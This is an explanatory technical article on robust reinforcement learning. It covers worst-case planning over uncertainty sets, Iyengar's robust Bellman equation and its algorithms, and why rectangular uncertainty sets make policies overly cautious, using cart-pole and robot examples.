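# Robust reinforcement learning against environmental perturbations: worst-case planning, adversarial training and their failure modes

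## What does it mean for a policy to be robust to a changed environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to learn a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation. Engineers train many robot policies in simulation because practice on real hardware is expensive and can be dangerous. The simulator's physics never match the hardware exactly, and conditions also change after training, such as when a floor gets wet or a new battery adds weight. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical system. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of policies that still perform well under such differences.

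Two works, built on the same basic definitions, set out the main approaches to changes in an environment's physics. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) showed how to plan against the worst environment in a specified set. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, which trains policies in simulation against a learned opponent that pushes the simulated robot off course.

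### The cart and the pole

A common teaching example is a cart that carries a pole on a hinge. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* is a software version of a task that Barto, Sutton and Anderson described. The hinge has no motor, the track has no friction, and the program can only push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* is similar but allows any force up to 3 newtons in either direction. Pinto and colleagues used a task of this kind.

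The state $s$ describes the system at one moment. Here it is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action $a$ is the push. Suppose the reward $r$ is one point for each time step the pole stays up. The policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

The transition kernel $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after a given state and action. Mass, friction and gravity affect the problem through $P$. For example, a heavier cart moves less under the same push, so the same state and action lead to a different next state. The usual theory assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The nominal model is the single kernel that a designer estimates from data or builds into a simulator.

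A policy's return adds up its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points if the pole never falls and about 20 if it falls after 22 steps.

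The value of a state, $v(s)$, is the expected return from that state onward. For the best policy under a known kernel, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr)$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, under the best available action. Suppose the pole leans right. A push to the right leads with probability 0.9 to a steadier state with value 80; otherwise the pole falls and earns nothing more. The value of that push is $1 + 0.99 \times 0.9 \times 80$, or about 72. If a push to the left reaches the steadier state with probability only 0.3, its value is about 25, so the best action is to push right and the state's value is about 72. If the track becomes stickier and the push to the right succeeds with probability 0.6, the value of that push drops to about 49. This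 calculation still uses 80 for the steadier state, but the stickier track lowers the value of later states too.

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) prove the standard results for finitely many states and actions. The Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state attains it. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the solution, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

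All of this takes $P$ as given. For a fixed policy the values are $v=(I-\gamma L)^{-1}r$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $L$ holds the state-to-state probabilities under the policy and $r$ now lists the expected one-step reward in each state. Because the formula inverts a matrix that depends on the kernel, an error in one of a state's transition probabilities can change the value of every state from which the system can reach that state. Grand-Clément therefore warns that a policy that performs well under the estimated kernel may not perform well under a nearby one. Iyengar likewise criticizes the common practice of estimating the kernel from past data and then planning as if the estimate were the truth. His robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over candidate kernels at each step.

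### What can change

The word "robust" covers several problems. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between policy and environment. Corrupted observations give the policy a false state without changing the physics, as when a faulty sensor reports a leaning pole as upright. Actions can be altered between decision and execution, so that the policy selects a push to the left but the motor delivers a weaker one. Rewards can also be altered, for example by adding a penalty for drifting away from the middle of the track. Changes in dynamics alter the transition kernel through mass, friction or outside forces such as wind. Iyengar's and Pinto's methods address this kind of change. *RobustRLlib* also lists delays in the control loop and changes in visual appearance as separate kinds.

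These categories overlap somewhat. If a motor reverses the push one time in ten, the effective kernel for "push left" is 90% the old kernel for left and 10% the old kernel for right, so random action errors are a special case of changed dynamics. Corrupted observations cannot be treated as changed dynamics in this way, because the policy no longer has the true state to act on. For a given policy and kernel, the return is a sum of rewards weighted by the discounted time spent on each state and action. Changing the kernel changes these weights, but changing the rewards does not, which is one reason Grand-Clément treats uncertain rewards as the somewhat easier case.

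Classifying shifts by kind is more useful for describing a problem than for choosing a method to solve it. Chen and colleagues ran 17 robust algorithms across 273 disturbance settings and found that the kind of shift a method targets does not reliably predict where it does well.

### Average, worst case and the space between

When several kernels are possible, a policy has a separate return under each one, and the designer has to decide how to combine them. The following example uses invented figures to compare two policies for the cart at three equally likely levels of track friction. Each entry for a friction level is the policy's return averaged over chance within that environment.

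| | Low friction | Medium friction | High friction | Average | Worst case | Mean of the worst two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 95 | 20 | 71.7 | 20 | 57.5 |
| Policy B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 68.3 | 65 | 67.5 |

Policy A is excellent on tracks similar to its training environment but drops the pole almost immediately on the sticky track. Policy B is mediocre on every track. A's average is higher than B's (71.7 versus 68.3), but its worst case is much lower (20 versus 65).

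The average is the natural objective for someone who runs many carts and knows how often each friction level occurs. Domain randomisation, which draws the physical parameters of each training environment at random, trains policies for this average. The ranking depends on the probabilities, however. If low and medium friction stay equally likely and high friction makes up more than about 38 per cent of cases, B also has the better average. Pinto and colleagues object that using the average assumes a known distribution over the model's parameters, and they expect many policies trained for it to fail in a different environment. Their experiments do not test that expectation directly, because their baseline is trained in one fixed environment rather than a random mixture.

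Computing a policy's worst-case return requires specifying which transition kernels the policy must withstand, but not how likely each one is. These kernels form the uncertainty set, and the policy's robust value is its expected return under the worst kernel in the set. Iyengar calls this kind of unknown "ambiguity", following a convention from decision analysis in which "uncertainty" means chance with known probabilities, like a fair die, and "ambiguity" means that the probabilities are themselves unknown, like a die of unknown weighting. Most later authors nevertheless use the term "uncertainty set".

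Because the worst-case objective ignores probabilities, it can select a policy with a lower average return. Suppose high friction occurs on one track in a thousand. The objective still selects B, and the owner gives up about 27 points on average to guard against something that almost never happens. Giving up return in the environments that occur to guard against implausible or impossible ones is called conservatism. An overly broad list of environments can even reverse the ranking. Suppose we add a fourth friction level, which no real track has, on which A scores 5 and B scores 4. A now has the better worst case by one point.

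Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between these two objectives. It is the average return over the worst cases, up to a chosen fraction of the total. The last column of the table uses a fraction of two thirds, so it shows the average return over the two worst friction levels. If the fraction is one third or less, only the sticky track counts and CVaR equals the worst-case return. If the fraction is one, CVaR equals the average over all cases. Policy B has the higher CVaR for any fraction below eight ninths, and A has the higher CVaR above that.

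CVaR is also a worst case over a limited set of distributions. Grand-Clément gives the standard result that CVaR at fraction $\lambda$ is the lowest average that reweighting the cases can produce when no case's probability is multiplied by more than $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at two thirds, the probability of each friction level can rise from one third to at most one half. The worst reweighting for policy A puts probability one half on each of the scores 20 and 95, which gives 57.5, as in the table. The designer still needs a starting distribution, but can treat it as approximate.

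### Nature as an opponent

A two-player zero-sum game is one in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. The friction table becomes such a game if a designer picks the row, an opponent picks the column, and the designer receives the score while the opponent pays it. Against A the opponent picks high friction and the designer gets 20; against B the designer gets 65. So the designer picks B. In symbols, the designer solves

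$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;R(\pi,P)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set.

In this table, the order of moves doesn't matter. If the opponent has to commit before the designer chooses, high friction is still its best column and the result is still 65. Order can matter in other games, as in this example adapted from Grand-Clément. From a starting state, one action reaches a good state with probability $p$ and the other reaches it with probability $1-p$. The opponent chooses $p$ between 0 and 1, and the designer gets one attempt. If the designer commits first to either action, the opponent can set $p$ so that it always fails. If the opponent commits first, the designer can choose the better action and succeed at least half the time. A designer who moves first can remove this disadvantage by tossing a coin between the two actions, which succeeds exactly half the time whatever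 $p$ is.

The opponent, often called "Nature" in this field, is a way of describing the minimum in the formula, not a claim that the environment responds to the policy. If the true kernel lies in the set, the policy's expected return cannot be lower than its robust value. A designer who thinks high friction is unlikely may still want to know this lower bound, much as an engineer may rate a bridge for a load it will probably never carry. Iyengar introduces the adversary as an interpretation of the objective. He also warns that his particular adversary, whose choice at one moment places no limit on its later choices, is not always an appropriate model. It does not suit a fixed but unknown coefficient of friction, for example, because it can choose a different value at each moment.

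Iyengar and Pinto both use this game but specify the opponent and find the policy differently. Iyengar gives the opponent an explicit set of possible next-state probabilities for each state and action, which an analyst can derive from data as a confidence region. A calculation over all the states then yields the best policy and its robust value. The guarantee is only as reliable as the set, and the calculation is practical only when there are few enough states to work through. Pinto and colleagues wanted policies for simulated walking and hopping robots, whose states vary continuously, and they thought it infeasible to list every way a simulator might differ from the world. They specify only where the opponent may push and how hard. The opponent learns by reinforcement which pushes do the most damage, while the policy learns to withstand them. This works with neural networks and an ordinary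 physics simulator, but the learned opponent may miss the worst push, so the policy's return against it is not a guaranteed minimum.

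## How does Iyengar's robust dynamic programming work?

Engineers usually estimate the transition probabilities in the Bellman equation by counting how often each state and action led to each next state. Modest errors in these counts can greatly change a policy's estimated value. Suppose a policy for the cart and pole drops the pole with probability 0.02 at each step, and earns one point on every step up to and including the fall. With $\gamma = 0.99$ its value is $1/(1-0.99\times0.98)$, or about 34. An engineer who watches 200 such steps has almost a one-in-four chance of seeing two falls or fewer, which would make the estimated probability 0.01 or lower and the estimated value about 50 or higher.

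Planning makes the problem worse because it selects the actions with the best estimates, and so tends to favour those that happened to do well in the data. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet assume a limit on the error in each estimated distribution and derive upper limits on the resulting loss by tracking how the errors grow as the calculation steps backwards through time. Iyengar's method instead accounts for the errors when computing the plan.

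### Earlier work

The idea was about thirty years old when Iyengar worked on it. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the unknown probabilities as an opponent's choice and gave variants of policy iteration for the worst and best cases. They also considered a Bayesian version, which puts a probability distribution on the unknown probabilities. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described each next-state distribution by a finite number of linear inequalities and gave new algorithms for the worst case. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000) used a simpler description, with upper and lower bounds on each probability and reward.

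Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, showed that finding the best policy against the worst model is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. They found the problem tractable when the uncertainty set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

Iyengar complained that the papers in this literature that confined the probabilities to a region with flat faces did not explain how to construct the region from data, and that their methods needed at least ten times as much computation as ordinary planning. He also complained that nobody had examined how Nature's choice at one moment limits its choices at another. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui were working on the same problem at the same time, with aircraft routing as their application.

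### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Iyengar begins with a fixed number of decisions, $N$, and no discounting. For each state $s$ and action $a$ the designer specifies a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of probability distributions over the next state. The objective is the max-min return:

$$V_0(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}r_t+r_N(s_N)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right]$$

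The last term is a reward that depends on the final state. The policy may use the whole history of states and actions, and it may randomise. The minimum is over every way of choosing the distributions from the sets $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$.

Rectangularity is the assumption that the worst case can be chosen separately in each part of the problem. Iyengar's version, which later authors call sa-rectangular, makes the choice separate for every state and action, so the uncertainty set is a product:

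$$\mathcal{U}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{U}(s,a)$$

Any distribution from one set can occur with any distribution from another. Iyengar also lets Nature choose again at each decision, even when the same state and action repeat, so his model does not suit a problem where the coefficient of friction is fixed but unknown.

Grand-Clément also covers the weaker s-rectangular version, in which the choice of distributions is separate for each state, but the distributions for different actions in one state may depend on each other.

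The product form makes a recursion possible. Take a fixed policy that selects action $a$ in state $s$ at time $n$. Let $p$ be Nature's distribution for this step and $\bar P$ its choices for all later steps. The policy's worst-case return from here on is

$$V^{\pi}_n(s)=\min_{(p,\bar P)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\Bigl(r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[\text{later rewards}\mid s']\Bigr)$$

Under rectangularity, Nature has the same options for $\bar P$ whatever $p$ it picks. The probabilities $p(s')$ are never negative, so the sum is smallest when each bracket is smallest, and Nature can minimise all the brackets at once. The minimum over $\bar P$ therefore moves inside the sum:

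$$V^{\pi}_n(s)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\Bigl(r(s,a,s')+\min_{\bar P}\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[\text{later rewards}\mid s']\Bigr)$$

The inner minimum is the policy's worst-case return from the next state, $V^{\pi}_{n+1}(s')$, so we can minimize over one distribution at a time instead of over whole sequences of distributions.

Without the product form, this step can fail. Suppose the cart has to cross two patches of track in a steady wind of unknown direction. The wind helps on one patch and hinders on the other, so the chances of crossing are 0.9 then 0.6, or 0.6 then 0.9. Either way, the chance of crossing both is 0.54. A recursion that takes the minimum on each patch uses 0.6 twice and gives 0.36. This is a valid lower bound, but no wind in the set produces it.

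It remains to bring in the best policy. No policy can do better from the next state than the best worst-case return there, $V_{n+1}(s')$, so substituting that value gives an upper limit on what the designer can achieve. The designer can also get as close to the limit as desired, by choosing a good action now and continuing with a nearly optimal policy. The two bounds meet, which gives the robust Bellman equation:

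$$V_n(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl(r(s,a,s')+V_{n+1}(s')\bigr)$$

The calculation starts from the final rewards and works backwards. If the designer replaces each minimum with a maximum, the same argument gives an optimistic value, an upper limit on the return any policy can earn under any kernel in the set.

### Why a simple policy is enough

The equation also shows that the designer does as well with a deterministic Markov policy, which chooses one action based only on the current state and time, as with any other policy. The earlier history doesn't matter because the final reward depends only on the final state, so the best value one step earlier depends only on the state at that time, and so on back to the start.

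Randomising over actions does not help the designer because Nature chooses a separate distribution for each action. If the designer selects actions with probabilities $q(a)$, Nature can make each action as bad as that action's uncertainty set allows, so the designer gets a weighted average of the worst-case values. This average cannot exceed the largest of those values, so the designer does at least as well by always taking the action with the highest worst-case value.

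Tossing a coin helped in the earlier example because Nature could harm one action only by improving the other, so the set was s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. If Nature could choose the two success probabilities separately, it would set both to zero and the coin would be useless.

The same difference appears when researchers describe these problems as games. Iyengar (2005) states that robust dynamic programming is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, in which the designer picks an action, Nature responds, and each sees the other's moves. Grand-Clément links s-rectangular problems to concurrent games, in which the players move at the same time and a player can benefit from being unpredictable.

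### Who contributed what

Iyengar learned of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work while preparing his own for publication. In his technical report, he credits them with introducing sets based on statistical confidence regions and showing how to minimise over such sets efficiently, although he had reached those results independently. He claims credit for the theory, including the proof that the recursion gives the robust value, the role of rectangularity and the extension to infinitely many states. He writes that their 2002 report contains a version of the recursion that matches his only for convex sets, but no proof that a policy attains its value.

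Nilim and El Ghaoui's later publications answer part of this. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* states as a theorem that the recursion solves the problem, and refers to a longer report for the proof. It does not require convex sets, and the abstract of Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) also allows "possibly nonconvex sets". The convexity assumption, which Iyengar calls very restrictive, makes little difference to the calculation. An expected value is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum over a finite list of distributions is the same as over all mixtures of them.

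Iyengar's criticism about rectangularity is stronger. In Nilim and El Ghaoui's short paper, the uncertainty set for an action contains whole transition matrices, with one row for each state, and the recursion finds the worst case for each row separately. This is exact only if the rows can vary independently, an assumption they do not state. One of their examples violates it by setting a single limit on how poorly all the rows together may fit the data, so a poor fit in one row leaves less room for poor fits in the others. They then give every row the full range it could have had alone, which enlarges the set.

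Nilim and El Ghaoui also prove a result they call perfect duality: in their version of the game, the value is the same whether the designer commits first, Nature commits first or the two alternate. Iyengar's proofs are the clearer account of why the recursion is correct, but Nilim and El Ghaoui deserve at least equal credit for the efficient sets, as the abstract of Iyengar's journal version acknowledges.

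### Planning without a final step

Many control tasks have no natural last step. Iyengar then uses a discount factor and the same sets $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ at all times, and the equation becomes

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr)$$

With no last step to start from, the method needs another way to find $v$. Write $(Tv)(s)$ for the right-hand side. Iyengar proves that $T$ is a contraction, which means that applying it to two guesses $u$ and $v$ brings them closer together:

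$$\max_s|(Tu)(s)-(Tv)(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|u(s)-v(s)|$$

The proof compares both guesses under one distribution. Suppose $(Tu)(s)$ is at least as large as $(Tv)(s)$, and let $a$ be the action that attains $(Tu)(s)$. Let $p$ be the worst distribution for $a$ when $v$ supplies the later values. Nature could also use $p$ against $u$, so $(Tu)(s)$ is at most the result of $a$ for $u$ under $p$. The designer could also choose $a$ under $v$, so $(Tv)(s)$ is at least the result of $a$ for $v$ under $p$. The rewards cancel when the two bounds are subtracted, so $(Tu)(s)-(Tv)(s)$ is at most $\gamma$ times the average of $u(s')-v(s')$ under $p$, and that average cannot exceed the largest difference between $u$ and $v$.

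As in ordinary planning, the equation therefore has exactly one solution, and applying $T$ repeatedly converges to it at the same rate. This solution is the robust value. A stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every time step, can come as close to it as desired. If there are finitely many actions and Nature can attain a worst distribution, the policy that takes the maximising action in each state achieves the robust value exactly.

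### Two algorithms that carry over and one that does not

Robust value iteration applies $T$ repeatedly. For each state and action, it finds the worst distribution in the set and computes the expected reward plus discounted value under it. The best action's result becomes the state's new value. Iyengar's algorithm stops when a pass changes every state's value by less than $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(4\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the loss the designer will accept. The values are then within $\varepsilon/4$ of the true values, and the policy that picks the best action under them is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the algorithm stops once every change is below about 0.028.

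Robust policy iteration alternates two steps. It first computes the worst-case value of the current policy in every state. It then switches to any action with a better worst-case result under those values, keeping the old action where nothing improves on it. The algorithm ends when no action changes. The first step is itself an optimisation problem, in which the designer looks for the largest values that satisfy

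$$v(s)\;\le\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl(r(s,\pi(s),s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr)\quad\text{for every }p\in\mathcal{U}(s,\pi(s))$$

Each distribution adds one linear constraint. The values that satisfy all the constraints form a convex region, so standard methods apply if a few constraints can represent the whole set. Iyengar considers this step computationally demanding for most practical problems, and in his tests he instead repeatedly applied the equation for the fixed policy.

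Satia and Lave had evaluated a policy differently, by picking a distribution for each state, solving the linear equations for the resulting values, finding the worst distributions for those values and repeating. Iyengar objects that they did not show that this converges. There is good reason to expect that it does, because the procedure is policy iteration, which converges, applied to Nature's problem. Grand-Clément describes this problem as an ordinary planning problem in which the policy is fixed and Nature is the decision maker, trying to minimise the return.

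The third standard method for ordinary planning is linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. It looks for the smallest values such that every state's value is at least the result of every action there. In the robust problem, the constraint becomes

$$v(s)\;\ge\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr)$$

The constraint requires a number to be at least as large as a minimum over the set of distributions, so the inequality has to hold for some distribution in the set, not for all of them. Values that satisfy at least one of several linear inequalities form a union of regions, which is generally not convex, so a point halfway between two acceptable solutions can be unacceptable. Linear programming does not work on such a region, and Iyengar concludes that the method does not appear to have a tractable robust version.

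### Finding the worst distribution

Every method above must repeatedly find the distribution $p$ in $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ that gives the lowest average of $w(s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')$, where $w(s')$ is what the designer gets if the next state is $s'$. Let $q$ be the nominal distribution.

Suppose that an action can lead to three next states with values 10, 5 and 0, and that their nominal probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The nominal average is $7+1+0=8.0$. Now let Nature choose any distribution whose L1 distance from the nominal one, the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, is at most 0.2. Moving probability from one state to another changes both probabilities, so Nature can move at most 0.1. It does the most damage by moving this from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average falls to 7.0. An alternative action that gives 7.5 for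 certain would therefore be chosen under robust planning but not under nominal planning.

With an L1 radius of $\kappa$, Nature always moves up to $\kappa/2$ of probability to the worst next state. It takes this first from the best state, then from the second best if the best runs out. When the best state has enough probability to cover the whole move, the answer is the nominal average minus $\kappa/2$ times the gap between the best and worst values. In general, Iyengar gives it as

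$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\left\{\mathbb{E}_q[w-\mu]-\frac{\kappa}{2}\Bigl(\max_{s'}\,(w-\mu)-\min_{s'}\,(w-\mu)\Bigr)\right\}$$

where $\mu$ is a list of reductions, one for each next state. The best choice of $\mu$ lowers the highest values to a common ceiling, which accounts for states whose probability Nature has used up.

Iyengar reaches the L1 set as an approximation to another set, which has a firmer basis in statistics. Relative entropy measures how far a distribution $p$ is from the nominal $q$:

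$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}$$

It is zero only when the two are equal. When $q$ comes from observed frequencies, the distributions with $D(p\,\|\,q)\le t$ form an approximate confidence region for the true one, with a radius $t$ that shrinks as the data accumulate. The minimum over this set is

$$\min_{D(p\|q)\le t}\mathbb{E}_p[w]=\max_{\beta\ge0}\left\{-\beta t-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[e^{-w/\beta}\bigr]\right\}$$

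The search over all distributions reduces to a search for a single number $\beta$. The worst distribution is the nominal one with each probability multiplied by $e^{-w(s')/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to add up to one, which shifts probability from good states to bad ones. If $t$ is large enough, the best $\beta$ is zero and all the probability goes to the worst next state.

The third family uses the chi-squared distance, which squares each change and divides it by the nominal probability:

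$$\sum_{s'}\frac{(p(s')-q(s'))^2}{q(s')}\le t$$

Iyengar finds the minimum over this set to be

$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\left\{\mathbb{E}_q[w-\mu]-\sqrt{t\,\mathrm{Var}_q[w-\mu]}\right\}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_q$ is the variance under the nominal distribution. For a small radius, $\mu$ is zero, and the robust result is the nominal average minus $\sqrt{t}$ standard deviations. An action whose outcomes vary more then receives a larger penalty.

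For the same $t$, the relative-entropy set contains the chi-squared set, because relative entropy never exceeds the chi-squared distance. The L1 set contains the relative-entropy set if its radius $\kappa$ is large enough. Iyengar sets $\kappa=\sqrt{2\ln(2)\,t}$, which is correct when relative entropy is defined with base-2 logarithms. But his other formulas use natural logarithms, which require a radius of $\sqrt{2t}$, about 20 per cent larger.

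With $t=0.02$ the correct L1 radius is 0.2, so all three sets can be compared on the example above.

| Set | Worst probabilities for 10, 5 and 0 | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution only | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 8.00 |
| Chi-squared, $t=0.02$ | 0.640, 0.226, 0.134 | 7.53 |
| Relative entropy, $t=0.02$ | 0.615, 0.232, 0.153 | 7.31 |
| L1, radius 0.2 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 7.00 |

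The action with a guaranteed 7.5 beats the uncertain action under relative entropy and L1 but narrowly loses under chi-squared, so an approximation made for computational convenience can change the plan. Iyengar calls the chi-squared set a "conservative" approximation because it stays within the original set. In the sense used elsewhere in this subject, it is the least conservative of the three because it covers the fewest kernels.

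The sets also differ in whether they allow transitions that are absent from the data. If a next state never occurred in the sample, its nominal probability is zero, and under relative entropy or chi-squared it stays zero whatever the radius. The resulting policy does not account for, say, a fall not yet observed from that state and action. The L1 set lets Nature move probability to any state, including unseen ones. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe sets that reverse the order of $p$ and $q$ in the relative entropy, which can give unseen states some probability.

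Each calculation is fairly fast. Computing an ordinary average over $|S|$ next states takes on the order of $|S|$ operations. For relative entropy, Iyengar finds $\beta$ by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing it. Each halving takes about as much computation as one ordinary average, and the number of halvings depends mainly on the accuracy required. For chi-squared and L1, the main work is sorting the next states by value, which takes on the order of $|S|\log|S|$ operations. If the set is a list of $K$ separate distributions, planning takes $K$ times as much computation as usual, as Nilim and El Ghaoui note.

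### How long it takes in practice

Iyengar timed his algorithms on randomly generated problems with 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and chi-squared uncertainty sets, averaging over ten problems for each setting. With 500 states, ordinary value iteration took about 4.7 seconds and the robust version took 8.2 to 8.9 seconds, a little less than twice as long. Robust policy iteration took 50 to 70 per cent longer than ordinary policy iteration. The size of the uncertainty set had almost no effect on running time.

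Both versions of value iteration needed between 150 and 155 passes, as the contraction result predicts. Rewards went up to 10, and Iyengar stopped when changes fell below one millionth. Each pass multiplies the change by about 0.9, so a change of 10 takes about 153 passes to get that small. Since both versions needed about the same number of passes, all the robust version's extra time came from finding the worst distributions.

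The gap widened as the number of states grew.

| States | Ordinary value iteration (seconds) | Robust value iteration (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 600 | 9.4 | 17.7 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 33.3 | 84.0 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 136.4 | 649.5 | 4.8 |

Iyengar's analysis predicts that the ratio should grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Between 400 and 2,000 states that logarithm rises by 27 per cent, but the measured ratio more than tripled. Iyengar notes that the robust times were still below his calculated upper limit but were approaching it and might cross it in larger problems. The code may explain this, since at 200 states the robust program was faster than the ordinary one even though it does more work, and Iyengar warns that neither program was optimised. The measurements support his claim that robustness adds a modest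 amount of computing time for problems with several hundred states, but they do not confirm the predicted growth. Nilim and El Ghaoui's statement that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost" is likewise based on a count of operations.

Both methods still have to visit every state. Dividing each of the cart's four measurements into only 20 levels gives 160,000 states, eighty times as many as in Iyengar's largest test. He restricted his work to problems that ordinary planning can solve and left robust versions of approximate methods as an open problem.

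## Why does choosing the worst case in every state make policies too cautious?

Rectangularity makes the robust Bellman equation exact by allowing the worst distribution to occur in every state at once. Real errors seldom combine this way, because one cause may hurt a policy in some states and help it in others, and independent errors rarely all reach their limits together. A policy planned for the worst case in every state can therefore give up return to guard against a transition kernel that cannot occur.

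### A chain of ten steps

Suppose a robot has to carry a fragile part across a workshop in ten steps. The designer estimates that the robot slips with probability 0.05 at each step, but the data are consistent with any value up to 0.15. The robot earns one point for crossing without a slip and nothing otherwise. It could instead leave the part on a nearby bench for a guaranteed 0.40 points.

Under the nominal model, the crossing succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 0.599, so the robot should cross. Under a rectangular set, Nature can raise the slip probability to 0.15 at all ten steps. The crossing then succeeds with probability $0.85^{10}$, or 0.197, so the robust policy chooses the bench. If the nominal model is right, that choice loses about 0.20 points per trip. If Nature can raise the slip probability at only a few steps, the robust policy crosses instead.

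| Steps at their worst | Probability of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.599 | Cross |
| 2 | 0.479 | Cross |
| 3 | 0.429 | Cross |
| 4 | 0.384 | Bench |
| 10 | 0.197 | Bench |

Whether the bench is too cautious depends on where the errors come from. Suppose each step independently has a one-in-twenty chance of being at its upper limit, and otherwise has the nominal slip probability. Then at most two steps are at the limit in 98.8 per cent of cases, and all ten are in about one case in ten trillion. The worst case in the rectangular set is too unlikely to plan for. But suppose the estimate is uncertain because nobody knows whether the floor will be wet. A wet floor raises all ten slip probabilities together, so 0.197 is a real possibility and the bench is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a guarantee.

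A shared cause therefore makes rectangular planning too cautious only if that cause cannot produce the worst case in every state at once. The steady wind in the previous section could not, because it always helped on one of the two patches.

Shapiro, in *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, states the general relation. He works with costs; for a total reward $R$ and two stages it reads

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_P[R]\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_P\Bigl[\min_{P'\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_{P'}[R\mid s_1]\Bigr]$$

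On the left, Nature picks one kernel for the whole run, while on the right it can pick another after seeing the state $s_1$, so the worst case there is at least as bad. The stage-by-stage calculation can therefore understate a policy's worst-case return but never overstates it. The two sides are equal if one kernel in the set is the worst at every stage, whatever has happened so far, as with the wet floor. Shapiro also cites an argument by Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian that the right-hand side is, in a certain sense, the tightest bound that can still be calculated stage by stage, which would make the extra caution unavoidable in a recursive calculation.

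### One parameter behind two actions

The chain has only one way to cross. When a state offers several actions, Iyengar's sa-rectangular sets make policies even more cautious, because Nature can choose the worst case for each action separately, even if the same physical quantity governs them all.

In the full, three-state version of Grand-Clément's coin-tossing example, the choice repeats. Action 1 still reaches the good state with probability $p$ and action 2 with probability $1-p$, and a failed attempt leads to a bad state. The good and bad states both lead back to the start, and only the good state pays a reward, of one point. If a policy chooses action 1 with probability $x$ on every visit, its return is

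$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\bigl(xp+(1-x)(1-p)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the total discounted reward of a policy that reaches the good state on every trip, which is about 4.74 when $\gamma=0.9$. The bracket is the chance of reaching the good state on any one trip.

Let $p$ lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A policy that always takes the same action, whether 1 or 2, guarantees only 0.4 of the maximum, or 1.89. An even mixture of the two actions succeeds half the time whatever $p$ is, so it guarantees 2.37.

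An sa-rectangular set has to include kernels in which both actions reach the good state with probability 0.4, although no value of $p$ produces such a kernel. The robust value under this set is 1.89, with or without mixing. A designer relying on that value would choose an alternative worth 2.1 and lose 0.27 of guaranteed return.

An s-rectangular set makes the two actions share one $p$ and gives the correct 2.37. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) credits Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) with showing that a recursion solves such problems efficiently if the set is compact and convex. A stationary policy is then enough, but it may have to randomise.

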